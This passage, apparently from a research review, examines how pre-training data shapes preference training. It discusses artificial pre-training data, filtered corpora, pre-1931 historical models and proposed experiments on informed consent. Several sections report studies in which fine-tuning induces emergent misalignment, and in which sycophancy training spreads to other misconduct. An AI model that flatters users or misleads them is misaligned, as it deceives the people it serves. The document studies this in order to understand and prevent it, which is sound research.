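Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a small model from scratch on invented tasks. Each task had two valid kinds of answer, which they labelled "aligned" and "misaligned", and they varied the proportion of misaligned answers in the pre-training data. They then trained the model to give aligned answers everywhere, before fine-tuning it on misaligned answers for one task in one subject area. A higher proportion of misaligned answers in pre-training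 made the misalignment spread further for a hard task but made little difference for an easy one.

Misalignment also spread more widely from tasks on which the model was already accurate. The labels in this world were arbitrary, so neither result can depend on what malice means. Askin and colleagues found that, in ordinary language models, misalignment transferred more between prompts that shared a task, such as giving advice, than between prompts that shared a subject, such as medicine.

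The closest test with real text provides weaker support for the role of frequency, since none of Tice and colleagues' corpora consistently protected models against emergent misalignment. But all of those corpora still contained many human villains, and the features that Vetter and colleagues traced came from stories about villains.

### Ordinary preference data

None of these experiments used ordinary preference data that rewards both honesty and pleasing the rater, but the explanations make different predictions about it.

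| Explanation | What the model should learn | Test that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Inference about a character | The traits of whoever would have given all the chosen replies | Flattery that the user requests should spread much less than unrequested flattery |
| Ease of training | More of whichever trait raises the chosen replies' probability most for a given change in the weights | The strength of each trait's effect before training should predict the result |
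| Frequency in the corpus | The trait that more often accompanies such replies in pre-training text | Changing the proportion of honest and flattering advisers in the corpus should change the result |

On the persona account, a few comparisons in which a flattering falsehood wins could have a large effect, because a sincere adviser would almost never give such a reply. The effect should also extend beyond flattery, since people who flatter often mislead in other ways. Domingues and colleagues found some evidence for this. Fine-tuning on a dataset designed to teach sycophancy raised other kinds of misconduct by an average of 0.33, more than twice the effect of incorrect financial advice. Most of this difference did not show up on the eight standard questions, where the misalignment rates for the two datasets were 17% and 18%. However, the training used demonstrations of plainly sycophantic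 answers, and real ratings are far more mixed.

If ease of training decides, the model could become a flatterer even if honesty and pleasantness never conflicted in the ratings. Suppose a unit change in the weights raises the log-odds of the chosen replies by 3 if it strengthens pleasing and by 2 if it strengthens honesty. By the reasoning in the medical example, pleasing would contribute nine parts of the increase and honesty four. Both traits would grow, and the model would look well trained until it faced a case where they conflict, such as a user sharing a bad poem.

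For a direct test, researchers could measure how strongly honesty and pleasing the user each affect the output of several base models, then train the models on preference data in which the honest reply is always also the pleasing one. They would then ask the trained models about bad poems, where an honest reply would not please. They could also add a few comparisons to the training data in which the flattering reply is preferred, with the user asking for flattery in one version of the data but not in the other. Differences between the resulting models would show how much they infer from apparent intentions.

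## Whether the corpus must contain the concepts at all

Nearly all the models in the experiments on honesty and emergent misalignment were pre-trained on text about villains, flatterers and sincere advisers. According to the selection view, later training depended on that text. The starting-point view predicts that a model could learn the same preferences about as easily from weights shaped by very different data. Comparing the two views requires models that were never trained on a broad corpus, or were trained on one with something missing.

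### Brackets and cellular automata

Artificial data can replace some natural text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of brackets before training them on English. In the most useful strings, every opening bracket must later be closed, but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". A billion-parameter model trained only on web text reached a certain loss after 1.63 billion tokens. With about 30 million tokens of brackets first, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer, so each bracket token replaced roughly 17 tokens of English.

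The type of data matters. Training smaller models on random strings first led to a higher loss on English than skipping that step. Strings with the same short-range statistics as the brackets, but without the pairing rule, did worse than real brackets.

To see what the model kept, Hu and colleagues also identified the half of its attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) that mattered most for brackets. After training on English, the model worked much better with only those heads than with a random half of its heads. It also became better at grammar, for example at preferring "Only Bill would ever complain" to "Even Bill would ever complain".

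Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained models first on moving patterns instead. Each pattern is a 12 × 12 grid of cells with ten possible states, and a small random network computes each cell's next state from the cell and its neighbours. Every sequence has its own random network, so a model can predict the next grid only by inferring the rule from earlier grids. Starting with 164 million tokens of this data lowered perplexity on natural text by up to 6% in the main experiments, and worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of English. Lee and colleagues propose that natural text is useful for pre-training because of its "structure, rather than its semantics".

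Jiang and colleagues report savings of a similar kind with simple algorithmic data, which made up 0.1–0.3% of training. With this data, their models reached the usual loss with 55% of the ordinary web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

Some of these gains may be due to poorly chosen starting values. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity from training on cellular automata first. It then changed only the size of the random numbers that represent tokens at the start of training. This improved the model trained without automata by 9.0%, and the automata no longer made any difference. With well-chosen starting values, brackets and automata still helped models that were then trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of English, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. For a fixed amount of computation,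 English was the better training data, even when only 100 million tokens of it were available and had to be repeated.

The models in that study also lost their skill at predicting the artificial data after training on English. This suggests that less carries over than the early gains implied. It is still consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding about attention heads, because a head can remain useful for grammar after the model can no longer predict brackets.

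A more basic limit on what these experiments can settle about concepts is that all the models were later trained on natural text. Lee and colleagues' largest model was trained on 98 billion tokens of it. The experiments show that some of the *structure* a model needs can come from elsewhere, but not that a model can do without the rest of what natural text provides.

### Nonsense text and the task's own data

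The summarisation study by Krishna and colleagues avoids this problem because its models went directly from training on random three-letter strings to summarising real documents. The training exercises used meaningless strings but still required skills, such as copying every sentence that contained a keyword or finding the largest number.

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. The last row shows T5, a standard model pre-trained on a large web corpus.

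| Training before summarisation | News | Very short news summaries | Film reviews | Basketball reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| Nonsense, 21 exercises | 35.2 | 20.4 | 15.7 | 39.1 |
| Wikipedia text, same exercises | 34.1 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 38.6 |
| Nonsense, fill a gap and copy the rest | 34.5 | 20.8 | 11.8 | 36.2 |
| Nonsense, fill the gap only | 10.2 | 16.1 | 15.1 | 20.4 |
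| Nonsense, continue with unrelated nonsense | 9.2 | 15.8 | 12.3 | 33.7 |
| T5 | 39.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 37.5 |

Pre-training on nonsense text with the 21 exercises recovered an average of 95% of T5's gain on the news and basketball tasks, but only 37% on the other two. On film reviews, replacing the nonsense with Wikipedia text raised the share from 38% to 62%. Condensing critics' opinions into a sentence seems to depend more on pre-training with real language than picking out facts from a news story does.

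The gap-filling rows help explain why nonsense is useful. When the model no longer had to copy the surrounding text, its score on news fell from 34.5 to 10.2, about the same as with no pre-training, so on news the nonsense had mainly taught the model to copy. On basketball, however, practising on unrelated random text, which nobody can predict, raised the score from 4.0 to 33.7. This gain seems to come purely from making the model easier to train, although the model may also have learned to write long passages divided into sentences.

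Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, tried pre-training on the task's own text. They took ten sets of labelled examples, hid the labels, and trained a small model to detect words that another network had substituted into the text. Then they fine-tuned it on the same examples with the labels. They measured the share of the gain recovered as

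(own text − no pre-training) / (broad corpus − no pre-training),

where each term is a score after fine-tuning and the broad corpus was Wikipedia plus books. For sorting news stories by topic, the three scores were 94.34, 91.75 and 93.72, which gives 131%. The average over the ten sets was 104%, so the broad corpus was on average unnecessary. On harder tasks, such as answering questions about a passage or choosing a sensible continuation of a story, two models recovered about 40% to 80%.

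They cite a similar result for finding and outlining objects in images, where pre-training only on the task's own images worked as well as pre-training on ImageNet, a large general collection.

Of the ten datasets, the one on toxic comments comes closest to moral judgement. The model recovered 95% of the gain on it, and a larger model of another design recovered 56%. But the smaller model had scored 97.8 out of 100 without pre-training, so there was little left to gain. The dataset also contained 59 megabytes of real comments, many of them insults, so the concept was present in the data. These experiments also fine-tuned on tens or hundreds of megabytes of labelled text. A broad corpus might matter little with that much data but a great deal with a thousand examples, which is the case the selection view mostly concerns. Krishna and colleagues say that the ability of large models such as GPT-3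 to do tasks without examples clearly suggests that knowledge carries over.

### Preferences and control without a corpus

Preference training does not always need pre-training. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained networks from scratch using people's comparisons of simulated robots' behaviour on eight tasks. With 700 comparisons, which carry at most 700 bits of information, training nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on all eight.

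However, they had to learn something simple. In tasks of this kind, the network receives a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, and a good reward is often close to "move forward quickly without falling over", which is a fairly direct function of those numbers. A reward model for text receives tokens, and to prefer an honest answer about whether a bridge is safe, it needs to represent what the words mean, some facts about bridges, and perhaps what the writer believed. A network with random weights would have to learn all of this from the comparisons, so developers normally start with a pre-trained language model. Even then, they use far more than 700 comparisons, such as the 200,000 pairs for Olmo 3.

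Robots that learn from cameras are a harder case because they aren't given the positions of objects as numbers. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hung, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to pretrain the part of the network that processes images. The paper's own method trains the network on a small set of successful demonstrations of the task. The network learns to predict how much reward each action will lead to, and to score good actions above others.

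Compared with starting from random weights, this preparation raised average success from 90.6% to 97.8% on three simulated tasks and from 79.1% to 90.5% on fifteen others. Robots also needed 2.08 times fewer steps to reach the same success rates. These gains did not require a broad corpus, and training on one did not help in this case. DINOv2, a general vision model trained on 142 million images, did no better on average than random weights.

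That result depended on the learning algorithm. With PPO instead, DINOv2 raised success on the three tasks from 86.4% to 90.6%, and Hung and colleagues' method raised it to 96.8%.

These robots do better when the starting representation contains what the task requires. On a part-fitting task, a linear probe predicted the object's angle relative to the gripper with an R² of 0.81 (1 would be perfect) after Hung and colleagues' preparation, compared with 0.60 for DINOv2 and 0.45 for random weights. The experiment is evidence against the need for a broad corpus, but also against the idea that all well-conditioned weights are equally good.

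In Hung and colleagues' work, the training objective also affected which concept the network picked out. When they trained the network only to predict reward, its predictions depended little on the camera image, because in successful demonstrations the position of the robot's own arm already shows how far the task has progressed. Substituting arm readings from another moment changed the prediction by 90% of the full amount, while substituting the image changed it by 9%. Requiring the network to rank actions removed this shortcut, because the right action depends on where the object is.

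### Optimisation, computation and concepts

"Pre-training helps" can therefore mean several things, and the experiments on artificial data mostly concern the top two rows of this table.

| What pre-training supplies | Which later tasks should become easier | A result that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that are easy to optimise | Nearly all, by similar amounts | Better starting values removed the advantage of cellular automata |
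| General computation, such as copying or matching | Any task that uses the operation, whatever its subject | Without copying, nonsense no longer helped with news |
| Particular concepts | Tasks that use the concept, and few others | In Yang and Park's artificial world, true city coordinates helped and shuffled ones did not |

A task can separate these effects only if it requires something that one corpus contains and another lacks. Grammar is a poor choice because matching a verb to its subject across a long clause resembles matching a bracket to its partner, so we would expect success on grammar if brackets taught general computation. Simple control tasks are no better, because the input nearly gives the quantity that matters.

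Learning about honesty or harm is different from learning grammar. The same sentence, "The bridge is safe", can be a truth, a mistake or a lie, and telling a mistake from a lie requires some representation of what the speaker knew. Bracket strings and cellular automata contain no speakers. A network trained on such data could possibly learn about lying from a few thousand comparisons, but success at subject–verb agreement is almost no evidence that it would.

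### The missing experiment

A direct test would remove one moral or social concept from a pre-training corpus, run the same preference training on the resulting models, and measure how much the removal hindered that training. No study discussed here has done all three.

Informed consent, the idea that a patient should understand the risks of a treatment before agreeing to it, would be a reasonable concept to test. It is much narrower than honesty, so there is some hope of removing it from the corpus. Researchers would pre-train one set of models on a corpus without passages that describe or depict informed consent. To keep the comparison fair, they would pre-train another set on the same corpus with an equal amount of unrelated medical text removed instead.

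Both sets would then learn from identical comparisons, in which the better reply explains a treatment's risks and the worse one leaves them out. The researchers would count how many comparisons each model needed to reach, say, 90% accuracy in situations unlike those in training, such as a scientist recruiting volunteers. They would do the same for a preference that has nothing to do with consent, such as a preference for shorter replies. If N₊ is the number of comparisons needed with the full corpus and N₋ the number needed after the removal, the cost that belongs to the concept itself is

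[N₋(consent) / N₊(consent)] / [N₋(brevity) / N₊(brevity)].

Suppose consent takes 1,000 comparisons to train with the full corpus and 8,000 without the passages, while brevity takes 500 and 600. Filtering has then multiplied the number of comparisons needed by 1.2 in general and by 8 for consent, a ratio of about 6.7. The starting-point view predicts a ratio near 1, while the selection view predicts a much higher one.

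A high ratio would not settle the dispute between selection and construction. If the filtered models eventually learned the concept and used it in new situations, a supporter of the construction view could say that post-training had slowly built it. If the models only ever learned to "mention some risks", that would favour a stronger form of the selection view. If the ratio were close to 1, the models might have assembled the concept of consent from parts the filter had left in the corpus, such as permission, risk and deception. Filtering out one of those parts as well would test this.

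Researchers would also need to train several models on each corpus, because results vary with the random seed. The replies in the comparisons contain text about consent, which could teach the concept directly. Researchers could limit this by keeping the replies short and using the same ones for every model.

An experiment that adds a concept instead of removing one might be easier. Researchers could invent a social rule and add thousands of documents describing it to one corpus. The other corpus would get documents with the same vocabulary but no consistent rule. They wouldn't have to search the web for indirect mentions, though an invented rule might lack the many connections that real moral concepts have.

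### Models that stop at 1913 or 1930

Filtering studies come close to this experiment, but they leave the general concepts in the corpus. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical tokens from pre-training. For their largest models, the effect on medical ability was equivalent to a 7,000-fold slowdown in training. They report that these models "can still be aligned on the forget domain" (medicine), so a model can apparently learn how to behave towards a subject it knows very little about. But the ideas of advice, danger and refusal still appeared throughout the remaining text. Tice and colleagues similarly filtered out discussion of AI but kept other writing about deception.

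Models trained on historical text have larger gaps. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, which should contain no descriptions of chatbots. They fine-tuned it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, then used DPO with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. During DPO, the judge's average rating of the model's instruction-following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

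Making something like an assistant therefore doesn't require text about AI assistants. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' suggestion that the Assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters, since people who wrote etiquette manuals are helpful characters of a sort. But the rating doesn't measure how much more training the old corpus required. Some of the model's manners also came from the judge. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version was "speaking in listicles" after this training.

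Programming gives a better idea of how much missing content matters. Levine and colleagues showed pairs of models several Python functions and asked them to write another, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models in each pair had the same design, but one had learned from pre-1931 text and the other from the web, which includes code. The historical models did far worse, though they improved slowly with more computing. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In one, the model received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter by five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Some general grasp of reversing an operation had carried over from old books to code, but the transfer was limited. The test involved no fine-tuning, so it measures only learning from a prompt.

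Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, kept modern influence out of fine-tuning as well. They pre-trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from 1700 to 1913 and, following LIMA, fine-tuned it on about 1,000 examples. Apart from common function words, every word in the responses had to come from a period document. The model won 46.5% of comparisons, judged by GPT-4o mini, against another historical model that had been fine-tuned on responses a modern model wrote freely. A version fine-tuned on about 288,000 examples won 42.0%. A thousand examples were again about enough for general conversation, even without web text in pre-training. But on a stricter test with checkable instructions, the version with 1,000 examples did significantly worse than Levine and colleagues' larger model.

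Neither group has measured how hard it is to teach a historical model a modern value, but the models needed for such a test exist. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the team has released a counterpart to the 1930 model with the same design and training compute. Levine and colleagues trained this counterpart on modern web text. The term "informed consent" entered medical law only in the 1950s, so researchers could train both models on the same comparisons about doctors and patients and count how many each needed to learn to favor informed consent.

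The two corpora differ in far more than one concept, though. Errors in machine transcription alone make old text much less useful. In Levine and colleagues' tests, training on machine-transcribed text achieved 30% of the performance that the same amount of computing achieved on human-transcribed versions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The comparison with an unrelated preference, such as brevity, would correct for some of these differences between the corpora.

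Leaks are harder to correct for. Luo and colleagues' model could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because their filter had let in late volumes of periodicals that began before 1913. They warn that modern social values could also have leaked in, and that these are difficult to detect because someone has to elicit particular responses and judge them. For example, a modern attitude to patients in an unsigned footnote is harder to recognise than a dated event.
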